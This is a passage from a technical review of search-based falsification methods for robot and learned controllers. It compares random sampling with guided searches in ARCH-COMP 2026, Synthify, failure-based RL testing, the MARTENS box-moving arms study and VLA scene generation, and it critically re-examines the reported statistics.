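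The network correctly classified 83 to 94 per cent of its test data as safe or unsafe. On peg-in-hole, MORTAR raised the success rate from 82 to 86 per cent for PPO and from 92 to 98 per cent for TRPO. It added an average of 1.3 milliseconds to each time step, short enough for real-time use. The paper states that MORTAR had the highest success rate on every task under the standard requirements, but according to its own figures, MORTAR lowered the TRPO policy's success rate on ball balancing from 100 to 93 per cent.

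These improvements would hardly affect the falsification rate. After the repair, the TRPO policy still fails in 2 per cent of peg-in-hole runs, so a random search with 300 runs would find a counterexample more than 99 per cent of the time. The average number of runs to the first failure would show the improvement much better, rising from about 12 to 50.

Both the software and the controllers have changed since these experiments. Wang and colleagues used Isaac Sim 2022.2.0, while *ROBOGATE* uses version 5.1 with a different physics engine, Newton. NVIDIA's current training software, *Isaac Lab*, includes assembly tasks based on part of a standard test board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Small policies trained for one task are still useful for this kind of work.

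Research on general-purpose manipulation has shifted to vision-language-action models and other policies that handle many tasks. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) tests such generalist policies on moving objects to and from conveyors under varied production-line conditions. It lists the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues among earlier industrial evaluations and argues that none of them systematically tested generalist policies under controlled production-line conditions.

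The falsification framework could in principle test these newer models, but the search methods may rank differently on them. In the household tasks that Peng and colleagues built in Isaac Sim, two fine-tuned models succeeded in about 32 per cent of runs. Random testing would usually find a failure on the first or second run, so a guided search would mainly be useful for finding particular kinds of failure, such as a collision during an otherwise successful run.

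## Search methods compared on other control systems

The larger comparisons of search methods test cars, aircraft, pacemakers and simple simulated plants, such as a pole balanced on a cart, but no robot arms. They are still useful because they cover many more methods than the Isaac Sim experiment, and several of them test learned controllers.

### The ARCH-COMP 2026 contest

Khandait and colleagues report on the 2026 edition of the annual ARCH-COMP contest, in which eight falsification tools took part. Each team ran ten searches per requirement on its own machines, with at most 1,500 simulations per search, and submitted the inputs it believed were counterexamples. Khandait then checked whether these inputs were within the permitted range and violated the requirement. Khandait also belongs to the team behind one of the tools, Ψ-TaLiRo (also spelled PSY-TaLiRo), so the check was not fully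 independent, but the data are public and anyone can repeat it. The contest also includes uniform random sampling as a baseline.

Most of the searches choose signals that change during a run, such as a car's throttle and brake. Teams choose the shape of their signals in the contest's free class and must use a prescribed format in its fixed class. The format can matter more than the search method. One requirement is that a car's transmission stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling found a violation in one of ten searches in the free class and in all ten in the fixed class, where it took 21 runs on average.

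Five of the methods work as follows:

- ForeSee treats the requirement as a tree of smaller formulas and uses a tree search to choose which of them to score, which avoids comparing margins in different units. It then uses CMA-ES to look for a violation of the chosen formula.
- ConBO-LS, part of Ψ-TaLiRo, applies Bayesian optimisation to all of a system's requirements together, so that one run can provide information about several of them. After falsifying one requirement, it continues with the rest.
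- Part-X, also part of Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the input space into regions, fits a separate Gaussian process in each, and keeps dividing regions where the outcome is unclear. It then estimates the share of the input space that leads to violations, with 95 per cent confidence limits.
- CRLFal uses the learning agent described earlier, which chooses the input signal step by step.
- GLLMPro gives a language model, GPT-5, the requirement, a description of the inputs and the scores of earlier runs, and asks for up to eight new inputs at a time. A filter discards invalid and repeated suggestions before simulation.

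The table below shows how many of the ten searches found a violation in the free class. It includes ARIsTEO, which fits a fast approximate model to past runs, searches that model, and checks any violation on the original system.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| AT2: engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
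| AT54: after a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| CC4: recurring gap in a line of five cars | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Levitating magnet, looser tolerance | 0 | 0 | not reported | 9 | 0 |

CRLFal and FlexiFal, a tool that fits a decision tree to past runs, support only fixed-class inputs, so their teams copied the fixed-class values into the published free-class results. ForeSee's values for the transmission and the line of cars are also identical in both classes, which Khandait and colleagues do not explain. These duplicates don't undermine the contrast on AT1, because random sampling found no violation in either class. If random sampling and ForeSee were equally good, a gap of eight searches out of ten would occur by chance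 less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

On AT6b, random sampling needed 251 runs on average to find a violation, which suggests that about 0.4 per cent of inputs lead to one. ForeSee needed 252 runs, and ARIsTEO found no violation in ten searches. ARIsTEO's approximate model was linear and started from a single run, so it may have misrepresented the gear changes and led the search to the wrong inputs. On AT2, ForeSee failed in three searches, although random sampling needed only about eight runs.

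Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner. Some tools needed time-consuming tuning for each experiment, and the budgets differed. ConBO-LS had 1,500 runs to cover all of a system's requirements, and the transmission has ten requirements, so the results probably understate what ConBO-LS could do with a full budget for each one.

CRLFal had the best results on the transmission in the fixed class. It falsified all ten requirements in every search, averaging 13 to 53 runs, although its team limited each search to 100 runs. Random sampling never falsified AT1 in this class and averaged 472 runs for AT6b, but it was sometimes faster where violations were common. For one gear requirement, it averaged between one and two runs, compared with 13 for CRLFal.

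GLLMPro falsified AT1 and AT2 on the first simulation in all ten searches. The prompts kept the benchmark's original signal names, and full throttle without braking is an obvious way to make a car go too fast. GPT-5 may also have seen these long-published benchmarks during training. But GLLMPro also falsified the looser magnet requirement, a less obvious problem, in all ten fixed-class searches, compared with five for ForeSee and four for random sampling. On a requirement about gaps between cars, GLLMPro succeeded in only seven searches, while random sampling succeeded in all ten.

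### Part-X and its confidence limits

Part-X is attractive because it estimates what share of the input space fails, which would be useful to a tester even if the search found no violation. For AT2, it put this share between 9 and 18 per cent. This agrees well with random sampling, which took an average of 7.6 runs to find a violation, suggesting a share of about 13 per cent.

Other limits are hard to believe. For a requirement on second gear in the fixed class, Part-X gave an upper limit of zero, even though it had found violations in all ten of its searches, after 67 runs on average. For an F-16 flight controller, it found no violation and again gave an upper limit of zero, while random sampling found one in every search, after 147 runs on average. The two methods may have used different settings for the F-16, but that can't explain the second-gear result. Khandait and colleagues publish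 the limits without analysing them in depth. A tester who relies on these limits should check them against a batch of random runs.

### Falsifying learned controllers

Two of the contest's systems, the levitating magnet and a steam condenser, have neural controllers. The condenser must keep its pressure within a narrow band, and no tool falsified this requirement. Random sampling alone used 15,000 runs in each input class, so by the rule of three, probably fewer than 0.02 per cent of such random inputs violate it.

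According to Shi and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2022) tried the standard tools Breach and S-TaLiRo on AI-enabled control systems and concluded that both needed improvement. FalsifAI (2022) guides its search with the internal activity of the controller's network, so it requires access to the network, which a tester may not have if a supplier provides the controller.

Synthify, by contrast, treats the controller as a black box. It first fits its stand-in for the neural controller, a simple program called the proxy. For a simulated self-driving car, the proxy was one line:

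steering = 0.207·angle − 0.313·distance − 0.272,

where the angle and distance describe the car's position relative to the centre of the road. (The coefficients here are rounded.) Synthify then proceeds as follows:

1. Split the requirement into parts, such as "not too far left" and "not too far right", and choose one.
2. Search for a violation of that part by simulated annealing, with the proxy in control.
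3. Rerun any violation with the neural controller.
4. If the neural controller passes, adjust the proxy to imitate it better at that input. Otherwise, report a counterexample.

Shi and colleagues tested Synthify on eight systems, including a pendulum, a quadcopter and lines of four and eight cars. The controllers had between 440 and 1,200 neurons. They ran 50 searches in each experiment and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, which also used simulated annealing.

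Synthify found a violation in every search, while PSY-TaLiRo found one in 54.5 per cent of searches on average. The reported 83.5 per cent higher success rate is the relative difference between these two figures. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in at least 96 per cent of searches on four systems, in 42 per cent on the four-car line, and in none on the other three.

Synthify also found a first violation 12.8 times faster, taking 2.6 seconds on average compared with 33.2 for PSY-TaLiRo. This comparison excludes the three systems on which PSY-TaLiRo found no violations. It also depends heavily on the four-car line, where Synthify took 1.0 seconds and PSY-TaLiRo took 129.2. Without that system, Synthify was about three times faster.

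Shi and colleagues chose the eight systems from a collection of 15 and left out seven whose controllers had never violated a requirement in earlier experiments. The results therefore provide little evidence about controllers that rarely fail. The experiment also had no random baseline, so it is unclear how many of the easier systems needed a guided search.

### Proxy or choice of parts?

Shi and colleagues removed Synthify's components in turn to see what each contributed:

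| Version | Searches that found a violation | Time for 50 searches | Parts violated at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthify | 100% | 97.0 s | 83.9% |
| Without adjusting the proxy | 87.5% | 94.5 s | 71.4% |
| Without any proxy | 51.7% | 781.3 s | 53.1% |
| Without choosing parts | 100% | 78.1 s | 46.0% |
| PSY-TaLiRo | 54.5% | 543.1 s (five systems) | 35.3% |

The gains in success rate and speed come from the proxy. Without it, Synthify succeeded about as often as PSY-TaLiRo and took about eight times as long as it did with the proxy. Without the choice of parts, Synthify still succeeded in every search and was slightly faster. It needed both components to cover many different parts, since neither alone covered much more than half of them.

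The proxy speeds up the search because it stands in for the neural controller, which took 78.8 per cent of the computing time in PSY-TaLiRo's searches on the self-driving car. The simulated car took only 14.2 per cent. The higher success rate is harder to explain, because both tools had the same number of searches. A linear controller may produce a smoother score, which simulated annealing can follow more easily.

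Synthify can pick the part with the lowest score so far or pick one at random, and in these experiments it picked at random 90 per cent of the time. When Shi and colleagues varied this setting, always picking the lowest-scoring part covered 59.8 per cent of parts, always picking at random covered 83.3 per cent, and the 90 per cent setting covered 93.3 per cent. But the 90 per cent setting covered only 83.9 per cent in the main experiment, so its lead over purely random choice may be noise. A tester could probably get most of the benefit by always picking at random.

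### When reward is a poor guide

Researchers who test reinforcement learning agents in Gym-type environments often score each run by its training reward. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) argue in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this works badly for well-trained agents. In Cart Pole, where the agent must balance a pole on a cart for 500 steps, every successful run earns exactly 500, so the reward can't show which successes were close to failure.

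This argument applies less directly to robustness scores. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright, so a run with a maximum tilt of 3 degrees has a margin of 9 degrees, and one with a maximum tilt of 11 degrees has a margin of 1. A search could use that difference to move toward a failure. But the "eventually" operator tends to produce flat scores, which can bring the problem back.

Lin and colleagues instead propose Prior Random Testing, which uses knowledge of the task. For each input, the tester names the value that should make the task hardest, usually an extreme such as the highest starting speed. The method starts near those values and places each new test in the largest gap left by earlier ones, working through the inputs one at a time. If an input ranges from 0 to 1 and the earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test goes at or near 1, because 1 is 0.3 from the nearest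 earlier value, while the midpoint between 0.3 and 0.7 is only 0.2 from its nearest. If the hardest value is in the middle of the range, a simple transformation swaps the middle and the ends.

The four agents tested each failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random runs. The table gives the average number of runs to the first failure over 20 searches. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD all use the reward. The first two mutate earlier tests, while QD is an evolutionary search for varied behaviour.

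| Environment | Inputs | Prior Random Testing | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | QD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 2 | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 |
| Humanoid (walking robot) | 47 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 |

On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, ordinary random testing beat all three reward-guided tools. The result was different on Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The failures there were off to one side of the input range, not in the middle as Lin and colleagues had expected, and MDPFuzz could follow the low rewards surrounding them. MDPFuzz's average of 96 runs doesn't include the 2,000 successful runs it received as preparation.

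On Humanoid, Prior Random Testing had the lowest average, but its advantage over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant. The experiment didn't include a method that just tries the corners of the input space. Cart Pole has 16 corners, so such a method might have done nearly as well there.

In each of three environments, Lin and colleagues found that failures tended to cluster in similar places for agents trained with three different algorithms. A tester could therefore use an old policy's failures to choose the first tests for its replacement. Lin and colleagues also found isolated failures away from the expected regions, which is a good reason to keep spreading tests out.

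### Searching for different failures

Biagiola and Tonella's INDAGO (*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, 2023) also learns from past failures, specifically those that occurred during training. It trains a small network to predict from the initial configuration whether a run will fail, then searches for configurations with a high predicted chance of failure, without simulating each one. It found 50 per cent more failures than the leading sampling method of the time.

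A search that only maximises the predicted chance of failure can return many versions of the same failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) presents INDAGO-Nexus, which builds on the earlier tool by also rewarding configurations that differ from those already selected. An evolutionary algorithm produces a set of compromises between the two aims, and the tool then picks either the configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure or the "knee point", which best balances the two.

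Bartlett and colleagues ran both tools 50 times on three agents. To count distinct failures, they grouped the recorded runs by similarity. The figures below are medians for INDAGO-Nexus with the knee-point rule:

| Agent | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus | Distinct failures, INDAGO | Reduction in time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 7 | 5 | 18% |
| Self-driving car | 5.5 | 3 | 67% |
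| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 36% |

In the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO (10 compared with 14.5) but more kinds of failure. The greater variety depended on using the knee-point rule to pick a configuration. When INDAGO-Nexus instead picked the configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure, it found only three or four distinct failures, fewer than INDAGO.

The time savings are less certain. Bartlett and colleagues ran a few of the self-driving configurations on a different, considerably faster computer. INDAGO's times also barely varied between runs. In the parking task, their median was 150.5, and the middle half fell within 0.03 of each other. This suggests that a fixed search length determined when INDAGO reached its first failure. If so, INDAGO-Nexus may have been faster mainly because it stopped searching sooner.

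### Which findings apply to robot arms

The most transferable finding is that guided search can perform worse than random sampling. This happened with Simulink models and Gym-type agents, for several reasons. Nelder-Mead also did poorly on the Isaac Sim tasks. A comparison on robot arms should therefore always include random sampling as a baseline.

CRLFal's success on the transmission probably wouldn't carry over to a search over initial configurations, where a learned adversary makes only one choice per run. The F-16 is a closer match in this respect, because its search varies only three starting angles. Random sampling needs an average of 147 runs to find the first violation, so it would succeed in about 87 per cent of searches limited to 300 runs.

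Scoring parts of a requirement separately should also work for robot arms, because the scale problem depends more on the formula than on the machine. Synthify's proxy probably won't give the same speed gain, at least for small arm policies. If the controller takes a share s of the computing time, replacing it can make each run at most 1/(1 − s) times faster. At 78.8 per cent, as in the self-driving example, the limit is 4.7 times. If the policy takes only 10 per cent of the time and contact physics takes the rest, the limit is 1.1 times. A proxy could save much more time with a vision-language-action model, which takes far more computation. But Shi and colleagues name image inputs as Synthify's main limitation, because a linear program would need a coefficient for every pixel.

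Starting with the hardest configurations is promising for arms. An engineer can reasonably expect trouble at full reach, near obstacles or with unusually slippery objects, and trying these first takes few runs. The Mountain Car result shows that such expectations can be wrong, so the remaining runs should cover the rest of the space. Using training failures, as INDAGO does, is also practical, because training an arm in Isaac Lab produces many failed episodes that an engineer could save. However, an engineer may learn little about the finished policy from failures early in training.

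Results on Humanoid, a MuJoCo task with many joints and ground contact, are a reason for caution about all of these gains. Prior Random Testing had its smallest advantage over random testing there, and INDAGO-Nexus found no additional kinds of failure. The cause could be contact with the ground or the large number of inputs, which was 47 in Lin and colleagues' version. An experiment on a robot arm could separate the two by running the same methods first with only one object's position varying, and then with friction, obstacles and lighting varying as well.

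## An industrial case study of camera-guided robot arms

Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues tested simulated versions of two industrial arms that move boxes. The arms use learned vision and conventional motion software. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*, presented in the industry track of the software engineering conference ASE 2024, describes the team's framework, MARTENS. Two of the four researchers work at Sycodal, the project's industrial partner.

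### The two arms

Both systems use a Kinova Link 6 arm to move cardboard boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. One arm has a suction gripper and handles boxes of 17 by 14 centimetres. The other has a parallel gripper, whose two jaws close on the box, and handles boxes of 12 by 8 centimetres. A fixed camera above the conveyor photographs the boxes, and YOLOv8, an object-detection network, estimates the centre and rotation of each one. The arm moves the box detected with the highest confidence, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the network detects no more boxes.

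Each test starts with three boxes. It fails if the arm can't pick up a box, places a box more than 5 degrees from the target orientation, or leaves a box more than half its size away from the target position.

The team trained a separate network for each arm on 960 images rendered in Isaac Sim and validated it on another 240. Both networks reached a mean average precision of 0.98 out of 1 on the validation images, a measure of how well the predicted boxes match the labelled ones. In random tests, however, the suction arm failed 49 per cent of the time and the parallel-gripper arm 2.5 per cent, so the image score was a poor guide to whether the arm would complete its task.

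The suction arm's high failure rate may be partly due to the tests rotating boxes by up to 30 degrees either way, when the training images only went up to 25. If rotations are independent and uniform, 42 per cent of random tests contain at least one box outside the training range. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other network had the same ranges and rarely made large errors. A tester could check the effect of the wider range by counting the failures in which every box was within 25 degrees.

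### The search

MARTENS represents a test with n boxes as 3n + 1 numbers: each box's x position, y position and rotation, plus the light level. The boxes must not overlap, and all must be in the camera's view.

A genetic algorithm searches this space for tests with a high fitness,

F = (w₁/k_p)·E_p + (w₂/k_r)·E_r,

where E_p is the network's largest position error for any box and E_r is its largest rotation error. The team set both weights, w₁ and w₂, to 0.5 and the scaling constants to k_p = 0.01 and k_r = 1. If positions are in metres, as the ranges suggest, an error of 1 centimetre adds 0.5 to the fitness, and so does an error of 1 degree. A scene with errors of 0.6 centimetres and 4 degrees scores 0.3 + 2 = 2.3.

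These constants give rotation errors more weight than position errors. The team counted a prediction as inaccurate if it was off by more than 1 centimetre or 5 degrees. A 1-centimetre error adds 0.5, while a 5-degree error adds 2.5. Dividing each error by its own limit would fix this, which is the same scale problem as before.

The search starts with 40 random tests and creates new ones as follows:

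1. Crossover cuts two parent tests at the same random point and swaps the numbers after it. With a cut after the sixth number, a child inherits two boxes from one parent and the third box and the lighting from the other.
2. One kind of mutation raises or lowers some of the numbers by 10 per cent. The other moves one box to a new random position and rotation.
3. If boxes overlap or leave the camera's view, the test receives a low fitness.
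4. If two tests are nearly identical, the algorithm removes one of them.

The 10 per cent mutation hardly changes numbers close to zero. If a box is rotated by 2 degrees, the mutation changes that angle by only 0.2 degrees, so the search depends on the other mutation and on crossover for larger changes.

Each search was limited to 220 tests, enough for the initial 40 and fewer than five further generations. A test took 280 seconds on average for the suction arm and 310 for the parallel-gripper arm, so a single search took 17 to 19 hours. Humeniuk and colleagues ran five genetic searches and five random ones on each arm, which would take about 15 days in total if run one after another.

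### Why the score measures vision error

More than a third of searches on the parallel-gripper arm would find no failures in their first 40 tests, so pass/fail labels would give them no initial guidance. The vision error still distinguishes those tests, because a scene with a 4-degree error scores higher than one with a 1-degree error even if the arm succeeds in both.

The disadvantage is that the score ignores everything the arm does after the network locates the boxes. Suppose two boxes are so close together that the gripper's jaws don't fit between them, and the network locates both perfectly. The test fails, but its fitness is zero, so the search discards it as one of the least promising. A robustness score based on where the boxes end up would count this failure, though it might give the search less guidance when the arm never picks the box up.

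### Soft and hard failures

The researchers call a failure soft if the network's prediction was inaccurate and hard if the prediction was adequate but the arm still failed. In a near-fail, the prediction was inaccurate but the arm completed the task. The table combines the five searches of each kind.

| | Suction, random | Suction, genetic | Parallel gripper, random | Parallel gripper, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
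| Tests | 1,093 | 1,082 | 1,100 | 1,084 |
| Failures | 532 | 794 | 27 | 34 |
| Soft failures | 510 | 782 | 9 | 12 |
| Hard failures | 22 | 12 | 18 | 22 |
| Near-fails | 26 | 45 | 33 | 112 |

Overall, the paper reports 25 to 50 per cent more failures than random testing, with an average of 31 per cent of tests failing. That average combines a failure rate of about 61 per cent on the suction arm with one of 3 per cent on the parallel-gripper arm.

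On the suction arm, the genetic search clearly did better, finding an average of 159 failures per search to random testing's 106. These counts would be expected to vary by only about seven from one search to the next. On the parallel-gripper arm, the gap between 34 and 27 failures could easily be due to chance, since two equally good methods would show a gap at least that large over 40 per cent of the time.

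The near-fails help explain the weak result. On the parallel-gripper arm, the genetic search found 124 tests with inaccurate vision, counting soft failures and near-fails together, while random testing found 42. The search's fitness function was designed to find such errors, but few of them made the arm fail. Across both methods, inaccurate vision led to failure in 95 per cent of cases on the suction arm and only 13 per cent on the parallel-gripper arm. A likely reason is that the gripper's jaws can straighten a box as they close, while a suction cup holds the box at the angle at which it makes contact, so a 6-degree vision error becomes a 6-degree placement error.

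Random testing found more hard failures than the genetic search on the suction arm, 22 compared with 12. The researchers attribute this to the fitness function, which rewards vision errors. Among tests without soft failures, the arm failed in 3.8 per cent of the random tests and 4.0 per cent of the genetic ones, which suggests that the search made hard failures neither more nor less likely in those tests. The genetic search left fewer tests in which the network was accurate enough for a hard failure to occur.

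The genetic search's failures also came from more diverse scenes than random testing's. The researchers measured each failed test's distance to the failed test most unlike it, then averaged these distances. The average was 0.49 for the genetic search and 0.41 for random testing on the suction arm, and 0.24 and 0.19 on the parallel-gripper arm. Both differences were statistically significant, but 50 nearly identical failures and one distant one would also score highly on this measure. In a similar comparison of how the tests failed, for instance by misplacing a box or getting stuck, the two methods did not differ significantly.

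### Two design flaws

The researchers retrained the networks and then examined the few failures that remained. They found two causes, neither of which was a vision error.

On both systems, the arm sometimes shook just before releasing a box and set it down crooked. Sycodal's engineers traced this to the calculation that converts a desired gripper position into joint angles, which breaks down at certain arm poses called singularities. They suggested moving the joints directly to escape such a pose, or pausing before release to let the arm settle. The simulated arm used NVIDIA's RMPflow controller, while the real one would use Kinova's own software, so the real arm may not shake in the same way.

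The parallel gripper also couldn't pick up boxes that were too close together, because its open jaws didn't fit between them. The engineers proposed a faster conveyor to spread the boxes out, or an extra movement to push a box clear before grasping it. This flaw comes from the size of the gripper and the gaps between boxes, so it should carry over to the real arm more reliably.

A search for hard failures could target the motion software directly. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) does this for surgical robots, whose instruments must pivot about a fixed entry point in the body. The framework generates only movements that the robot can carry out and identifies those that bring its motors close to their limits. In a case study with a known controller defect, the pattern of failures was consistent with the defect, but one cannot tell from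 the totals which failures it caused.

### Retraining on the failures

Each failed test also supplies training data, since the simulator records the boxes' exact positions. The researchers trained the existing networks further on images from failures and near-fails, keeping separate versions for the genetic and random searches. When they replayed the same tests, two of 1,397 failed on the suction arm and two of 206 on the parallel-gripper arm, a reported repair rate of over 99 per cent.

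That figure includes near-fails, in which the arm had succeeded before the repair. The parallel-gripper arm had only 61 actual failures. If the two remaining failures were among them, the repair rate for that arm was 97 per cent.

The replay is also an easy test, because the networks had just trained on images of the same scenes. It shows that they learned those scenes, but it is weak evidence about how they handle new ones. The replay also left out tests that had passed before the repair, so any failures the repair introduced could have gone unnoticed. A new search on the repaired networks, with the same limit of 220 tests, would address both problems.

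At least 70 of the 74 hard failures also disappeared, although the repair changed only the vision network. Humeniuk and colleagues conclude that more precise vision can compensate for some flaws in the control design. This is plausible, because a prediction could be off by almost 1 centimetre and still count as adequate. Some of these tests might have passed if rerun with the original network, since the simulator doesn't always produce the same result. The researchers reran the remaining failures five times to rule this out, but the failures that disappeared need a similar check with the original network.

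### Results on real images

The researchers photographed real installations that matched the simulated ones and labelled about 100 images for each arm. They first tested the networks on all these images without training on real data. They then trained on 60 per cent of the images, used 20 per cent for validation and tested on the rest, about 20 images per arm. The table gives the mean average precision.

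| Training data | Real test images | Suction | Parallel gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | about 100 | 0.911 | 0.723 |
| Simulated images and failed tests | about 100 | 0.915 | 0.822 |
| Real images only | about 20 | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| Simulated, then real images | about 20 | 0.936 | 0.871 |
| Simulated images and failed tests, then real images | about 20 | 0.948 | 0.892 |

Simulated images clearly helped when few real ones were available, but it is less clear how much the failure search added. Before any training on real images, the failed tests raised the suction network's score by only 0.004 and the parallel-gripper network's by 0.099. After training on real images, the gains were 0.012 and 0.021, which are too small to mean much on 20 images. An engineer who only wanted a better detector could get most of the benefit from ordinary random images rendered in the simulator.

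The parallel-gripper network scored lower on real images partly because the real camera has a fisheye effect, which distorts the outlines of the taller boxes. The simulated camera had no such distortion, and the simulator converted pixels to positions with perfect calibration. A search over box positions and light levels couldn't find failures caused by either simplification. The engineers recommended adding the fisheye effect to the simulated camera or reducing it in the real one.

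The real arms did not move in this experiment, and the researchers left that test for future work. The image scores therefore do not measure how often the complete system fails. Even a high score would be weak evidence that the system is reliable, because the two arms performed quite differently in simulation although both their networks scored 0.98.

### Later work on the search

The bibliography page *Dmytro Humeniuk* lists papers up to 2025 and includes no later study of robot arms. The closest follow-up, *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025), changes how the search represents a test. It tests a drone that avoids obstacles and a car that keeps to its lane. Its method, RILaST, first uses a quickly computed score to generate 10,000 difficult scenarios without running the full simulator. It then trains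 a variational autoencoder, a network that converts each scenario into a point in a new space and back. The genetic algorithm searches this new space, where most points correspond to difficult scenarios.

With 200 simulated flights per search, RILaST found 4.6 times as many drone failures as a genetic algorithm working on the original numbers, but only 59 per cent more than AmbieGen, which uses the same quick-to-compute score to decide which tests to simulate. Much of the gain on the drone therefore seems to come from that score. TUMB found a third more failures than RILaST, but they were much less varied. On the car, RILaST found at least three times as many failures as any other tool.

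Either method could suit box-moving arms, because each test of these arms takes about five minutes. The vision error on the first image could serve as the quick score, since measuring it doesn't require moving the arm. To look for hard failures, a tester could instead use the smallest gap between boxes.

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) tests the screw detectors of a robot that replaces laptop screens, without simulating the arm. Its tool, PROBE, adds a small, soft-edged patch of colour to a stored image and searches for faint patches that still cause errors. PROBE caused errors in 10 to 26 per cent of its attempts, depending on the detector, compared with 1.5 to 9.9 per cent for random search. Testing images is much faster than simulating an arm, but it can't show which errors would stop the robot from removing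 a screw. Inaccurate vision doesn't always make a task fail. On the parallel-gripper arm in MARTENS, about seven in eight tests with inaccurate vision still ended with the boxes in the right place.

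## Failure searches on vision-language-action models

The genetic search on the box-moving arms used the vision network's error as its score. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no comparable error to measure, because it outputs movements without separately estimating the object's position. Most failure searches on VLAs record only whether each run passed or failed.

The inputs are also harder to search. On the peg task, every point between two hole positions was a valid hole position. A VLA test might use a can or a sponge, and no object is halfway between the two. A method that follows a slope, such as Nelder-Mead, therefore can't search over the choice of object. Wording is harder still to search, because a paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the original instruction. One network also handles many tasks, so the tester has to divide the simulation budget among them.

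The searches described here use the simulator's success checker to determine whether each run succeeded. Other researchers have studied how to judge runs, using both automated tools such as VISOR and MANGO, and metamorphic testing, which compares a model's behaviour on related scenes.

### Random scenes and trajectory coverage

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VLATest*, described one of the first programs to generate test scenes for VLAs automatically. It builds a scene as follows:

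1. Pick the target objects at random from a database, and reject combinations that make no sense, such as an apple on top of a ball.
2. Give each target a random position and orientation, a minimum distance from the others.
3. If required, add distracting objects in the same way.
4. If required, change the brightness of the light and move or turn the camera slightly.

The team ran seven models, the newest from June 2024, on 1,000 scenes for each of four tasks. On average, the models picked up an object in 12.8 per cent of scenes, moved one object near another in 6.0 per cent, placed one on top of another in 1.2 per cent and put one inside another in 0.5 per cent. The highest success rate for any model on any task was 34.4 per cent. Each run took about 19.8 seconds, so a search of 300 runs, one at a time, would take about 99 minutes.

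A pass/fail label does not show how far the robot got. On the pick-up task, the models grasped the right object in 23.3 per cent of scenes and lifted it in 15.7 per cent, but the lift had to last five frames to count as a success. A tester could use these steps as a coarse score to distinguish a run that dropped the object from one that never reached it.

Wang and colleagues used trajectory coverage, a measure borrowed from research on self-driving cars, to judge whether 1,000 scenes were enough. They adapted it to mean the share of the table's area in which the tests had placed a target object. Ten scenes covered 9 or 10 per cent, 100 covered 62 to 66 per cent, and 1,000 covered the whole area, which they took as evidence that the tests were sufficient.

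This is weak evidence, because random placement would produce almost the same numbers. If the table had 100 equal cells, n random placements would cover about 1 − 0.99ⁿ of them, which is 10 per cent for ten placements, 63 per cent for 100 and practically 100 per cent for 1,000. The measure therefore depends mainly on the number of tests and the size of the cells. It also ignores the choice of object, the lighting and the camera, so a test set could reach full coverage with only one object and one lamp.

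The changes in lighting and camera position had large effects. Wang and colleagues took the 1,434 runs that had passed and repeated each one three times with the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer. Only 61.3 per cent passed again, and only 34.0 per cent did when they moved the camera instead. The largest model, OpenVLA, did best under the lighting changes, passing 77.9 per cent of its scenes again, compared with 17.2 per cent for a much smaller model, Octo-small. However, a model that passes a scene by luck may fail it the next time even if nothing changes. Repeating the runs under the original conditions would show how much of the loss came from this.

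### Choosing scenes by distance and predicted failure

*FATE-VLA* adds guidance to random scene generation, building on adaptive random testing. At each step, the program generates a set of random candidate scenes, measures the distance from each to the nearest scene already run, and runs the candidate with the largest distance.

Once at least one run has passed and one has failed, the program trains a surrogate model to predict the result of a run from the object, its position and its orientation. The surrogate is either a decision tree, which splits the scenes with a series of yes/no questions, or a random forest, which averages 150 such trees. The program retrains the surrogate after every run. Pass/fail labels work here because VLAs fail often enough to produce both results quickly.

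The simpler of the two algorithms sorts the candidates from most to least distant and runs the first one that the surrogate expects to fail. If it expects none to fail, the program runs the most distant one. The other algorithm gives each candidate a score,

α·p + (1 − α)·d,

where p is the random forest's predicted probability of failure and d is the distance to the nearest earlier scene, rescaled so that the closest candidate has 0 and the most distant has 1. The program runs the candidate with the highest score. At run i of N, the weight α is i/N, up to a maximum of 0.85, so the search explores at first and later concentrates on likely failures.

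The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate one selection among three candidates, with a budget of 200 runs. The columns on the right show how each candidate would score at different stages of the search.

| Candidate | p | Distance to nearest earlier scene | d | Run 80 (α = 0.4) | Run 120 (α = 0.6) | Run 180 (α = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 cm | 0 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
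| B | 0.6 | 4 cm | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | 6 cm | 1 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

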